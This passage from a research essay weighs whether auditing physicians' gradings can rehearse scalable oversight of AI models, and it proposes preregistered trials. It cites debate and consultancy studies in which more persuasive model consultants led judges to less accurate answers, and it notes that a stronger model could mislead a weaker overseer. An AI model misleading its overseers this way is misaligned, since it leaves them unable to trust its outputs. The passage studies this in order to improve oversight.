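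The method also has to work outside medicine. In the *FindTheFlaws* tests, the best models for finding errors varied by field. GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly at explaining errors in legal arguments, while the Claude models did well, although the legal set was small. Human auditors may vary in the same way. Starting with a method designed for medicine is reasonable, but if it only works there, it is evidence about auditing physicians rather than oversight in general. The simplest test is to give the same instructions to new auditors in tax law or chemistry.

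### The same audit on people and on models

To learn whether audits of experts predict audits of models, researchers could run the same audit on both. Physicians and a model would grade the same chatbot answers, with errors planted under the same instructions, and the auditors wouldn't know who wrote which gradings. The researchers would record their predictions before seeing the model's results.

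An audit needs predictions recorded in advance, because otherwise any result is too easy to explain afterwards. If the audit worked on physicians and failed on the model, a believer in the rehearsal could blame the model's unusual errors, and a skeptic could say the failure was obvious all along. In their experiments on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues had publicly predicted that people questioning a model would be more accurate than the model alone. Those people were less accurate, and the recorded prediction makes that result harder to explain away.

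No published study appears to have tested the same oversight method first on specialists in a field and then on AI models. The short-story experiment by Michael and colleagues comes closest, but its human experts were experts only in the sense that they had read a story the judge hadn't. The team also added GPT-4 several months into the project, so the comparison with it wasn't planned from the start.

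The experiment did produce something like a successful prediction, that consultancy would get worse as models improved. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested language-model consultants of different strengths. Judges agreed more often with the stronger ones and became less accurate as a result. This is probably the best evidence so far that results with people can predict results with models. But both studies used short stories and shared an author, so the second was hardly an independent test of the first.

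Other studies have changed the overseer instead. Carro and colleagues showed debates by AI models to people and to weaker models. People improved, but the results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The models also started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. In the COVID-19 experiments, Rahman and colleagues found that models given human-like personas judged debates better than people did, reaching up to 78.5 percent accuracy compared with 70.1 percent for people.

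An experiment with human overseers usually takes several weeks to set up, and a difficult case may take each person tens of minutes. With a weaker model as the overseer, researchers can try a new method in a few hours. This is a good way to find obvious flaws before hiring anyone, but it gives no practice in managing people, and its results may not match how people would perform. It can also make the problem too easy, because if the stronger model has no reason to mislead the weaker one, the weaker one can simply accept whatever it says.

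### Results that would change the argument

A randomized trial could test whether this rehearsal works. Half the researchers would spend a month auditing physicians' gradings while the other half did unrelated work. Both groups would then audit a model's answers in a field neither had studied, such as contract law. If the first group caught clearly more seeded errors without rejecting more good answers, the audits would have taught them something about oversight beyond medical knowledge. If a large trial found no difference, it would be hard to argue that commercial labeler audits build this skill.

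A different experiment could test whether the auditing methods that work best on people also work best on models. Researchers would rank several methods by how well they caught physicians' errors, predict the same ranking for a model, and then test that prediction. The two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six with three methods, and one time in 120 with five. The evidence would be stronger if the audits also missed the same kinds of error in both cases and got worse at a similar rate as the expertise gap grew.

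The case for the rehearsal would be weaker if the methods that did best with physicians did no better than the others with models, or if their advantage disappeared when the person planting errors knew the checks. A method that failed with physicians but worked with models would also weaken it, because developers who relied on the rehearsal would have discarded that method.
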